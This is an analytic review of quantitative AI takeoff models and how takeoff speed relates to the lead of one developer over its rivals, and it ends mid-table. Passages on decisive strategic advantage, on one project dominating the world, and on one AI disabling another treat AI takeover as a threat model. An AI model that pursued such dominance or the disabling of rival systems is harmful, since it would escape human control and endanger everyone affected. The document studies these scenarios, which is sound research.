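# Quantitative AI takeoff models that generate both takeoff speed and the gap between competitors

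## What the models represent: takeoff speed, lead and diffusion

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises unusually fast because AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems. Most quantitative models of takeoff calculate how many months or years AI takes to go from one level of capability to another. A few models, and some written scenarios, also describe how far the leading developer or country is ahead of the next, and how quickly its advances spread. The models differ in whether their equations support conclusions that connect these results, such as that a fast takeoff brings a large lead.

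### Why AI research by AI could speed itself up

Unlike most research, AI research creates a product that can take over part of the work. The blog Astral Codex Ten's account of Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy starts with coding assistants that might do 1 percent of the work of creating a new AI system, and follows that share up to 100 percent.

The number of AI copies matters as well as their quality. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer with enough chips to train an AI that can do software research can also run a great many copies of it. Astral Codex Ten quotes a rough calculation in which 20,000 human researchers double the efficiency of AI software about every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Because easy improvements run out, the calculation assumes that a doubling will take a hundred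 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI matches human researchers. With 100 million AI researchers, the first doubling would then take about a month.

That estimate holds only if the work divides well among workers, and some of it may not. A long training run takes months however many researchers are waiting for it, and new chips need factories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the two sides into one fraction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

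rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to make smarter. The rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, so progress accelerates when optimization power grows faster than recalcitrance. Once the AI itself supplies the effort, each improvement increases optimization power.

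The size of a lead matters more when progress is fast. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that accelerates research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If that century of progress took four years, a six-month lead could put a developer ahead by more than twelve years of progress at the old pace.

Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* puts the necessary lead at 0.3 to 3 years if the takeoff is gradual, whereas for much of human history a lead of 30 years was plausibly not enough. These figures are judgments about history, not measurements, but they explain why a gap of months between two AI companies gets so much attention when it would be unremarkable in most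 industries.

### Two developers six months apart

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two AI developers, a leader and a follower six months behind. He takes several of his numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On his capability scale, 0 is the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's milestone for AI that fully automates coding at an AI company, and 1 is AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain.

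**Takeoff speed** is how quickly AI capability moves between two named milestones. In Gan's baseline, A takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1.

Estimates of takeoff speed need to state their milestones, because authors use different ones. Davidson measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them, and estimates about three years. His report for Open Philanthropy describes the starting point as fairly arbitrary. At 5 percent, a single success such as automated driving could start the count, and at 50 percent AI might already be transforming the economy. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* he also measures the time from 20 to 100 percent of AI research and development alone, and puts about 10 percent on a takeoff of under one year, 30 percent on under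 three years and 70 percent on under ten. Takeoff is slower by this measure because he expects automation to reach AI research before the wider economy, so AI research is already running faster by the time AI can do 20 percent of the economy's tasks. Others measure takeoff by economic growth. CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, illustrates a slow takeoff with output growing by 10 to 30 percent a year before it accelerates further.

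**Calendar lag** is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level of capability. B's lag is six months because B can do today what A could do six months ago.

The **capability gap** is the distance between the two competitors on a stated scale at one date. When A reaches 0 on Gan's scale, B is at about −0.058, so a six-month lag is a gap of less than 6 percent of the whole takeoff. The same lag would be a much larger gap later on, because A takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and about 3 to cover the second, so its last six months cover more than half the scale. The gap also depends on the scale chosen. A leader-follower model from the research institute RAND tracks separate gaps in technology quality, intensity of deployment and hardware capacity, and a country could be ahead on one and behind on another.

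**Catch-up time** is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. In Gan's baseline it is 12 months, twice the calendar lag, because part of B's speed comes from learning from A. As B draws closer, it has less left to learn from A and must rely on its own slower research. The 12 months is an input to the model. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project and fitted B's equation to it and to the six-month lag. The fit implies that about 81 percent of B's initial progress comes from A.

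**Diffusion** is the spread of the leader's advances to followers through publication, staff moves, imitation, open release or theft. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) described AI companies that presented their latest work at conferences and sometimes released the source code, and listed the movement of staff and interns as another important channel. Even free information takes time to use, because someone has to understand the idea, implement it and make it work. During that time its originator has something close to a monopoly, so a follower can learn everything the leader publishes and still be behind.

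### The length of the takeoff and the interval between projects

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. His answer depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the usual interval between rival projects. Katja Grace (2014) writes in her summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 7*, that a faster takeoff widens the gap, and that the leading projects in Bostrom's historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of their closest rivals.

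Suppose B stays six months behind A. If the takeoff lasts a week, A finishes more than five months before B begins. If it lasts 20 years, B begins when one-fortieth of A's time has passed, so the two takeoffs overlap almost entirely. An 18-month takeoff is harder to judge, because B begins when a third of A's time has passed and the two then overlap for a year. Bostrom thought that A might still end up decisively ahead, since a project that starts just behind an accelerating leader can be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

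Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Gan's 18-month takeoff and Davidson's three-year takeoff are both moderate. They are also about as long as the historical gaps between competing projects. Bostrom's comparison of the two is least useful in this range, and other influences he listed matter more, such as the diffusion of ideas, regulation or expropriation of the winner's gains, and how easily a project can stay ahead once its lead is large enough.

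Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's summary, argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined unless its advantage outweighs its small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A larger project would need a smaller rise, so the argument is weaker for a leader that already controls a large share of the world's AI resources.

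*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, treats takeoff speed and the concentration of AI in a few projects as separate outputs. Speed affects concentration only through other factors. Even in an intelligence explosion, progress could accelerate uniformly, so no project can pull ahead.

In one simple model the length of the takeoff drops out altogether. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, ask whether the first powerful AI could permanently disable the second before the second can defend itself. Write T for the takeoff time, L for the lag between the two, and a and d for the time needed to prepare an attack and a defense. The earliest attack comes at T + a and the earliest defense at L + T + d. The first AI prevails if

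T + a < L + T + d, which reduces to a < L + d.

T cancels because the two AIs' takeoffs are assumed to last equally long, an assumption the two philosophers propose to relax. The result also concerns a different outcome from Bostrom's, since one AI can disable another without being far ahead in capability. Still, it is a useful warning that whether a six-month lag is long or short depends on more than the length of the takeoff.

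### What a correlation between speed and lead can mean

To claim that speed and lead go together is to make one of three quite different claims.

Within a single run of a model, takeoff speed and the capability gap can rise together. Suppose that B repeats A's path exactly, six months later. If A accelerates throughout, the gap widens every month. But another run with a faster takeoff would not necessarily have a larger lead, because B might be only two weeks behind in that run.

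A modeler can also do **many runs with different parameters**. Astral Codex Ten describes how Davidson does this for his model, which has sixteen main parameters and about fifty additional ones. He gives each a range of plausible values, draws one value for each, simulates the resulting world, and repeats. If the model included a second developer, one could check whether runs with short takeoffs also have large leads. The answer would depend partly on how the modeler drew the values. If the modeler draws B's lag independently of everything else and holds it fixed through the run, takeoff speed will be strongly correlated with the gap in capability but not with the lead in months.

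Among written scenarios, *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, combines rapid progress with a close race. According to Inference Magazine's review, automated AI research engineers arrive by January 2027, all AI research is automated by September, progress runs 50 times faster than today, and the United States and China are in an arms race. A pattern across several such scenarios would show what their writers found plausible, but it may establish little about how speed affects the gap between competitors. For example, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, yet Yudkowsky expects a few systems to hold most of the capability and Christiano expects many comparable ones. They also disagree about whether capability will jump suddenly around human level. If it does, one project presumably gets there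 first, so the jump could explain the concentration regardless of how fast progress is afterwards.

These links can be structural or assumed correlations. A **structural correlation** holds for every parameter value that a model's equations allow. For example, if B repeats A's path at a fixed lag, the capability gap equals A's progress during that lag, so the gap is larger when A progresses faster. An **assumed correlation** comes from the chosen parameter values, how the modeler samples them, or a scenario's plot. For example, Gan's baseline pairs an 18-month takeoff with a six-month lag because he took both from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

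### Which models contain a competitor

Most takeoff models track only the frontier, the highest AI capability anyone has reached so far. They don't include trailing competitors, so they don't generate a gap between competitors. These models include Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, Forethought's models of a software intelligence explosion (accelerating progress from better algorithms alone, with hardware held fixed), and the AI Futures Model, a numerical model from the group behind *AI 2027*.

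| Model or scenario | Takeoff speed | Gap between competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Computed, from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks | Not computed |
| Forethought models | Computed, with hardware held fixed | Not computed |
| AI Futures Model | Computed, between milestones that include the Automated Coder | Not computed |
| *AI 2027* | Stated as dates in the plot | Stated in the plot, for the United States and China |
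| Gan's leader-follower model | Computed, from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain | Computed at every date |

Only Gan's equations produce both quantities, but he chose their baseline values. He set the leader's research productivity so that the full-speed takeoff would last 18 months, and he set B's starting point to match the six-month lag. When something departs from that baseline, for instance when the leader slows down or pauses, the equations determine how much longer the takeoff lasts and how much of the lead is left.

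## How a lead in time becomes a gap in capability

A six-month lead is worth whatever the leader gets done in six months. The leader, A, covered the whole distance between itself and the follower, B, during the calendar lag, so:

capability gap = calendar lag × A's average speed during the lag

For a given lag in time, a faster takeoff means a wider gap in capability. But the lag can also change during the takeoff, and a faster takeoff can lengthen it, shorten it or leave it unchanged.

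### Two developers who share nothing

Finding out what happens to the lag requires an equation for speed. Gan multiplies the productivity of a developer's research by its research compute raised to a power:

speed = φ(F) × C^λ

F is capability, C is the computing power used for research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research when the developer's best AI is at level F. Gan sets λ to 0.5, so a developer needs four times as much computing power to progress twice as fast. He lets φ rise tenfold over the takeoff because more capable AI does better research. Improvements also get harder to find, and in models of a software intelligence explosion, the parameter r represents the balance between these two effects.

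Gan's full model adds diffusion from A to B. Without diffusion, each developer works alone. Because φ depends only on capability, both need the same total research effort for the takeoff, and they differ only in when they start and how fast they can supply that effort. The figures below are calculated from this equation, assuming a six-month starting lag, and are not estimates for real developers.

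If A and B are identical developers with fixed compute, they need the same time for every stretch of the scale, so B passes each level exactly six months after A. This lag stays the same however φ behaves and whatever the value of λ, but the gap in capability changes. With Gan's tenfold rise in productivity and an 18-month takeoff, B is 0.11 behind when A starts the takeoff and 0.60 behind when A finishes, on a scale where the whole takeoff is 1. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, the final gap is 0.40. If it lasts six months, the final gap is 1.00, because B starts the takeoff just as A finishes it.

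**A follower with less compute.** Now let B have less compute than A, with both amounts still fixed. Write L for the lag when B reaches the start of the takeoff, T for the length of A's takeoff, and C1 and C2 for the compute of A and B. B's takeoff lasts (C1/C2)^λ times as long as A's, so the lag at the finish is

L + T[(C1/C2)^λ − 1]

If A has five times as much compute as B and λ = 0.5, B takes 2.24 times as long as A to complete the takeoff. B finishes 28 months after A if A's takeoff lasts 18 months, and 13 months after A if it lasts six. The faster takeoff more than halves the final lag, but it leaves B further behind in capability when A finishes. B has only reached the starting point at that time in the six-month takeoff, while it has covered about 14 percent of the scale in the 18-month takeoff.

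The lag depends heavily on the exponent λ. If speed were proportional to compute (λ = 1), the 18-month takeoff would end with a lag of 78 months. With λ = 0.25, the lag would be 15 months.

**Equal compute that grows.** Suppose instead that A and B always have the same compute, and that it grows. B crosses each level later than A did, so it has more compute when it does, and the lag shrinks. If research capacity (compute raised to the power λ) grows at a rate γ, the lag at the finish is

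(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γL) − 1) × e^(−γT)]

In Gan's baseline, research capacity doubles every year, so if B begins the takeoff six months after A, it starts with 41 percent more capacity than A did. B's lag then shrinks to 2.4 months over an 18-month takeoff, but only to 4.4 months over a six-month takeoff, because B has less time to benefit from the growth in the shorter takeoff.

Gan reports the same 4.4 months for a slightly different event, in which A halts at the start of the takeoff and B, with equal compute but six months behind, catches up. The arithmetic is identical because in both cases B has to repeat six months of A's work with the larger research capacity available six months later.

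A faster takeoff shortens the final lag when B has less compute and lengthens it when both have equal, growing compute. In both cases, B's lag starts at six months, and differences in compute then lengthen or shorten it until the takeoff ends. A faster takeoff leaves less time for the lag to change, so it ends closer to six months.

This also holds when both influences are present. If A has five times B's compute throughout and the research capacity of both doubles every year, the final lag is 11.5 months after an 18-month takeoff and 8.7 months after a six-month one. In a very long takeoff, the lag would approach 13.9 months, the time B's research capacity needs to grow to A's present level. The lag would grow if B started six months behind and shrink if B started two years behind.

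| A and B share nothing; B starts six months behind | Final lag, 18-month takeoff | Final lag, 6-month takeoff | Gap when A finishes the 18-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute, fixed | 6 months | 6 months | 0.60 |
| A has five times B's compute, fixed | 28 months | 13 months | 0.86 |
| Equal compute, research capacity doubles yearly | 2.4 months | 4.4 months | 0.48 |
| A has five times B's compute, research capacity doubles yearly | 11.5 months | 8.7 months | 0.84 |

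In all four rows, the gap at the end of a six-month takeoff is 1.00, because a takeoff no longer than the starting lag ends before B's begins, however much compute B has.

The comparison between the 18-month and six-month takeoffs assumes that the shorter one is faster because research is more productive. If a takeoff is faster because compute grows faster, the result for equal compute reverses. For example, if research capacity doubled every three months instead of every year, and nothing else changed, the 18-month takeoff would last about nine months, and the final lag would be 1.3 months instead of 2.4. Readers therefore can't tell whether the lag grows or shrinks from a model that gives only the length of the takeoff.

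### Converging on one scale and diverging on another

Stretching or squeezing part of a capability scale does not change any dates, so A is still six months ahead however capability is measured. But the capability gap depends on the scale, and the gap between the same two AI models can shrink on one scale while growing on another.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will approach the performance of the largest. They compare a developer whose budget for training a model grows every year with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Their main scale is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, where lower is better. Loss falls with computing power according to an empirical formula:

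loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The 1.7 is a floor that remains however much compute is used. Each year, better hardware multiplies computing power per dollar by 1.4, and better algorithms multiply efficiency by 2.8. Both developers get these gains, but the larger one also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Its effective compute therefore grows 14-fold a year, while the meek developer's grows about fourfold.

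If two developers start with equal budgets, the gap in loss first widens because the large developer spends more. It later narrows because the large developer is so near the floor that further spending hardly lowers its loss, while the meek developer is still improving. With these numbers, the gap peaks 3.3 years after the start. Gundlach and colleagues date the peak to the early or middle 2020s if the starting budget is what it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019, about $25,000 to $50,000. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes about ten years after the start.

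Their constants also give the gap on other scales, as this worked arithmetic shows.

| Years since the budgets were equal | Gap in loss | Ratio of effective compute | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.20 | 70 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 0.09 | 340,000 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 0.01 | 110 billion | 9.6 years |

After 20 years, the meek developer has nearly caught up with the leader in loss but has fallen further behind in time. Its calendar lag has grown by nearly six months every year, because it needs almost two years to repeat what the leader does in one.

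Gundlach and colleagues offer several reasons to think that a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that the gap in scores also rose and then fell. The larger model's advantage lasted longer when a task required several correct answers in a row. They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would have to read to tell which of two models predicts it better. The amount is inversely proportional to the gap in loss, so the models become harder to tell apart as the gap closes.

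Evidence from real models is more limited. In data from the site Artificial Analysis, the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (pieces of words) had moved much closer to the best models overall on a harder version of MMLU. That comparison measures what a customer can buy cheaply. To estimate what a developer with little training compute can build, Gundlach and colleagues had only a rough substitute for compute, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in each model. By this measure the gap seemed to be constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

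Their argument is also about AI systems that learn by imitating human text, which offers only so much to learn. They are unsure whether it applies to systems that learn from their own experiments or from data that other AI systems generate. A tiny difference in ability can also decide a contest, as in a sprint.

### Which measures close the gap

Members of the same research group at MIT then worked out how far the result depends on the measure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider any measure P that never falls as effective compute rises. Let one developer's compute grow by a factor of b each year and another's by a smaller factor a, both above 1. They define the measure as meek if

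P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every such a and b and every starting compute C₀. Otherwise the measure is mighty, and some gap persists.

Any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that stops at 100 percent, is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit. For measures without a limit, the dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Taking one logarithm turns the developers' compute into straight lines with different slopes, so the distance between them keeps growing but their ratio approaches a constant. Taking a second logarithm turns that steady ratio into a steady gap. A measure is therefore meek if it grows more slowly than log log C and mighty if it grows at least as fast, provided that its growth is regular enough. Log log C grows so slowly that most measures without a limit are mighty.

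A small change in how capability is measured can determine whether the gap between competitors A and B grows or shrinks. Suppose a task has many steps, an AI has a small chance ε of failing at each, and one failure ruins the task. The longest task the AI completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. If A's AI fails at 0.1 percent of steps and B's at 1 percent, their success rates per step differ by 0.9 percentage points, and they can handle about 690 and 69 steps. If A then improves to 0.001 percent and B to 0.1 percent, they can handle about 69,000 and 690 steps. The gap in success rates has shrunk to about 0.1 points, but the gap in task length has grown from about 620 steps to about 68,000.

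Fogelson and colleagues work through such a case with data from METR, an organization that measures the length of software tasks AI systems can complete. They use an early METR estimate that the length of task the best models complete half the time doubles every seven months. Their meek developer starts level with the frontier at GPT-4, in March 2023, and follows the same path at 55 percent of the speed. With their constants, the gap in task length is about 40 minutes after two years and more than 14,000 hours after ten. The gap in success rate on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points and is below 3 points after ten years. They describe these curves as stylized estimates, not forecasts. A different doubling time would change the numbers, but the gap in task length would still grow and the gap in success rate would still close.

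Which measure to use depends on what the capability is for. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so the expensive model eventually has no advantage for her. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, so for him the expensive model's advantage keeps growing. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program adds nothing against humans, but it still wins against a weaker program. Some dangers also have a threshold, such as an AI becoming able to guide a novice through making a weapon. Once the leader has crossed that threshold, the 'calendar lag', or how long the follower takes to cross it too, matters rather than the capability gap.

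The same distinction applies between countries. According to Fogelson and colleagues, export controls on chips only delay a rival if the capability has a ceiling, but can sustain a lasting gap if it doesn't.

Both papers are weaker guides to a takeoff than to the long run. Fogelson and colleagues stress that the gap usually widens before it closes, and that closing may take a long time. In Gundlach and colleagues' constant-growth example, the gap in loss is still widening after three years, twice the length of Gan's takeoff. Neither models AI that speeds up AI research.

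If algorithms improved ten times as fast for both developers, the gap in loss would peak after seven months instead of 3.3 years, at less than a fifth of its original size. If spending and hardware also grew ten times as fast, the gap would peak after four months at its original size. These figures are also rough calculations. A faster takeoff still means a wider gap for a given lag, but the lag isn't fixed here. It depends on the difference in spending, which matters less when shared algorithms improve faster.

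The assumption that developers share their algorithms is a strong one. A leading company may keep its best algorithms secret, which would slow the meek developer down. Fogelson and colleagues reply that convergence on a meek measure still happens eventually, as long as shared progress doesn't stop entirely. They are right about the long run, but an eighteen-month takeoff may end long before convergence.

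### Kokotajlo's argument from a lead to dominance

A gap that is wide on some scale does not necessarily give the leader power over its competitors. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could come to dominate the world even if takeoff were gradual and spread over many projects. He accepted the premise of those who disagreed, that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance of such dominance at 30 percent or more.

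Kokotajlo began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and aircraft improved as quickly in the following century. He inferred that several times in the last 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should be worth as much as those 30 years were, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years should be enough. Leads of that size are common in technology.

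The standard objection was that no project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use all published discoveries plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most discoveries to work with, even if the rest of the world discovers far more each year. He thought a project could keep hoarding for several years, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, and investors already supported AI companies that made no profit.

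Paul Christiano objected that a project that hoarded its technology would have less money for chips and would fall behind those that traded, since companies routinely pay to use each other's private technology. He also thought that AI progress came mostly from compute, energy, data and other software, and less from the insights of a few clever people. To have more compute than everyone else combined, a project would need a large share of the world's spending, which would make it more a coalition of states than a project. Christiano agreed, however, that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that even Google could afford years of research on that scale without revenue, but suggested that a company could sell access to its AI while keeping its methods secret, as Google does with its search engine.

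Other readers questioned the 30-year figure. One pointed out that it came from great powers. An AI project with a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy and would have to double some 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés had arrived in Mexico with less than one hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population and ruled it three years later. Another reader mentioned Afghanistan, where the United States suffered a political defeat despite an enormous technological advantage. Neither example settles how large a lead is enough.

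The most damaging criticism came from Kokotajlo himself, who wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects that hoard everything to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind at the end. This is the result for identical developers with fixed compute. If most of the acceleration comes from public discoveries, like a strong wind pushing both cars, the distance grows only a little and the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

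The gap is the lag multiplied by the speed of progress, so the size of the mistake can be calculated. A leader three years ahead in a field that produces 100 ideas a year has 300 ideas that its rival lacks. By Kokotajlo's historical standard, it needs 3,000 to dominate, which is a lead of 30 years at that pace. If progress becomes ten times faster and the leader stays three years ahead, its lead grows to 3,000 ideas. But if the acceleration comes almost entirely from ideas that both can use, the leader still has little more than 300 that its rival lacks, which is a lead of about four months at the new pace. To dominate, it would have to increase that number tenfold by its own efforts.

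One commenter asked whether the ability to dominate shouldn't depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo thought this might well be the better model and called his own "a bit janky." On that view, a shrinking lead in months doesn't hurt the leader as long as its lead in ideas holds, but that lead no longer grows automatically as the 2019 argument assumed.

In his revised view, the outcome depends on how much of the progress the leader makes itself. He thought dominance was unlikely if the takeoff was widely distributed, but that a single corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead to dominate.

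## Compute-centric takeoff models and the competitor they leave out

If the outcome depends on how much of the progress the leader makes itself, as Kokotajlo came to think, a takeoff model has to distinguish the leader's progress from everyone else's. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, a later model from the research organization Epoch AI, are both based on computing power and model only the global frontier. But a second developer is easy to add to their equations, which gives a short formula for how far it lags behind the leader.

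### From spending to automated tasks

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AI that can do every cognitive task, even with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms reduce that amount, which the model expresses as growth in effective compute:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

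The three quantities multiply, so their growth rates add. The unit is the FLOP (a single arithmetic operation by a computer) at 2020 efficiency.

In Davidson's model, the largest training run so far determines which tasks AI can do. In his best-guess scenario, a run of 10^32 FLOP produces AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. A run of 10^36 FLOP produces AI that can do all cognitive tasks, so takeoff spans a 10,000-fold increase in the size of the largest training run.

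Davidson's evidence for the size of this gap was weak, and he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was possible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that AI might need two more improvements of that size to go from 20 to 100 percent, or about five orders of magnitude. Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. A 10 percent larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points, and if that relationship held over a much wider range, one or two orders of magnitude might be enough.

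In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer objected to much of this evidence. The reviewer argued that the gap is the difference in difficulty between the easiest and hardest useful tasks for an AI, so the compute needed to take a program from weak to strong at Go matters little. The reviewer also thought that comparisons between brains give only a lower bound on the gap, because some tasks are far easier for AI than others. Averaging several lower bounds, as Davidson seemed to do, therefore underestimates the gap.

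How fast the world crosses the gap depends first on investment. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI could readily automate 6 percent of tasks. The people and equipment in hardware research then grow by about 17 percent a year instead of 4, and the human workforce in software research grows by 25 percent instead of 20. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run also roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap.

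Davidson used past data to estimate how much research spending improves technology. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research doubles computing power per dollar about five times. Each doubling of spending on software research gives about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. The software figure is an estimate of r, the returns to software R&D. It is above the threshold of 1, but Davidson called the spending figures behind it shaky.

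### How automation feeds back into research

Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, which are formulas for calculating output from inputs. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labor and effective compute, and limits how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks in one of these areas. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by at least

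1/(1 − x)

AI copies can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did. That helps only up to a point, because the human tasks still hold up the rest. With Davidson's best guess about this bottleneck, even unlimited copies multiply output by no more than

1/(1 − x)³

Automating 20 percent of research tasks therefore speeds up research by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating half of them by a factor of 2 to 8. Physical inputs also limit the speedup. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI researchers with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. Software research is limited by the computing power available for experiments.

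The calculation is then a feedback loop. Faster research improves software and chips, and a richer economy spends more on chips. Both effects enlarge the next training run, which automates more tasks and speeds up research again.

Davidson's successive estimates separate the effect of this loop from the effect of investment.

| Calculation | Time from 20 to 100 percent of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, about half an order of magnitude a year, no help from AI | 8 years |
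| Full Takeoff Model, human investment only | 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, with automation of research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied parameters | 2.9 years |

The median takeoff is shorter than in the best-guess scenario partly because the simulations exclude worlds where AI could already automate a noticeable part of the economy. Excluding them lowers the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work. In the middle 80 percent of simulations, takeoff lasts 0.8 to 12.5 years.

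### What has changed since 2023

These results reflect when they were produced. The median date for automating all cognitive tasks was 2043, with a takeoff of 2.9 years. Epoch AI's description of the same model gives 2045 and 3.6 years. The "wake-up" was still a prediction when Davidson released a first version in January 2023. Later that year, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, described it as having since begun.

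Of Davidson's estimates, the one for software progress is the most clearly outdated. He conservatively assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years. Epoch AI's later model relies on studies in which the computing power needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. In a September 2023 talk at the AI company Anthropic, Davidson himself used faster rates of about fourfold growth a year in training compute and 2.5-fold in algorithmic efficiency, which together make effective compute grow tenfold a year. At that pace, effective compute would grow by four orders of magnitude in four years even if AI gave researchers no help, half as long as in his simple estimate. But some of that growth comes from rising spending, which can't continue indefinitely.

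Gan's model and the AI Futures Model start from the Automated Coder, so their takeoff times do not directly correct Davidson's three years.

### GATE and its planner

Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model and ran his simulations, work it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Its own model, *GATE* (2025), keeps the loop from investment to effective compute to automated tasks and back, but differs in how people decide what to invest.

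Davidson set the growth of spending by hand and described these assumptions as "hacky." GATE replaces them with an imaginary planner that chooses how much the world saves and how much it invests in chips, research and other capital, to maximize the value of present and future consumption. In the basic version, the planner foresees the consequences perfectly. An optional addition makes it uncertain about how much compute is needed for automation, and it learns as AI advances.

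GATE also makes rapid expansion more expensive. The price of additional chips rises when the world tries to buy many at once, and physical limits cap how efficient hardware and software can become. GATE also lets an AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. In one example, using up to 100 times as much computing power to run the AI can substitute for a training run ten times as large. Davidson's model had a similar option, but his main results left it out, and the reviewer urged him to switch it on. He estimated that it would bring full automation forward by about five years.

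Software improves in GATE according to

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is software efficiency, I is spending on software research, and θ sets the overall productivity of that research. If φ is positive, improvements get harder to find as software gets better. With λ = 1, software efficiency doubles 1/φ times each time cumulative spending doubles, so r equals 1/φ. Davidson's estimate of r = 1.25 corresponds to φ = 0.8.

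### One level of software for everyone

This equation has only one S, which multiplies the power of every AI chip in the world, including those already installed, whoever owns them. The Full Takeoff Model also has a single level of software, and its largest training run is the largest anywhere. Neither model divides the world's chips among developers. Epoch AI chose a single planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about market structure, and left alternatives to later work.

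Modeling a single level of software assumes that algorithms spread instantly. If a modeler gave some of the chips to a rival, the rival would have the leader's latest algorithms from the day the leader discovered them. Trained AI also spreads instantly in Davidson's model, which has no delay between developing an AI and using it throughout the economy.

GATE's optional treatment of research spillovers comes closest to modeling a competitor. It represents investors who ignore some of the benefits their research brings to others, as a company might if rivals could copy its discoveries. The planner then invests less in research, but the model still has only one level of software.

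Neither model can therefore produce a lead between competitors, which is not evidence that leads will be small.

### Adding a second developer

Let A have k times as much compute as B for its largest training run, with both using the same software. If their shares of the world's compute stay constant, A's effective compute is always k times B's. B's calendar lag L is the time since A had only one k-th of its present effective compute. If effective compute grows at a steady continuous rate g, it grows by a factor of e^(gL) during that time, so e^(gL) = k and

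L = ln(k)/g

The examples below use an illustrative fivefold ratio, but estimates of American and Chinese compute could replace it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson thought that effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow 100-fold.

| Growth of effective compute | Time to cross four orders of magnitude | B's calendar lag | A's effective compute relative to B's |
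|---|---|---|---|
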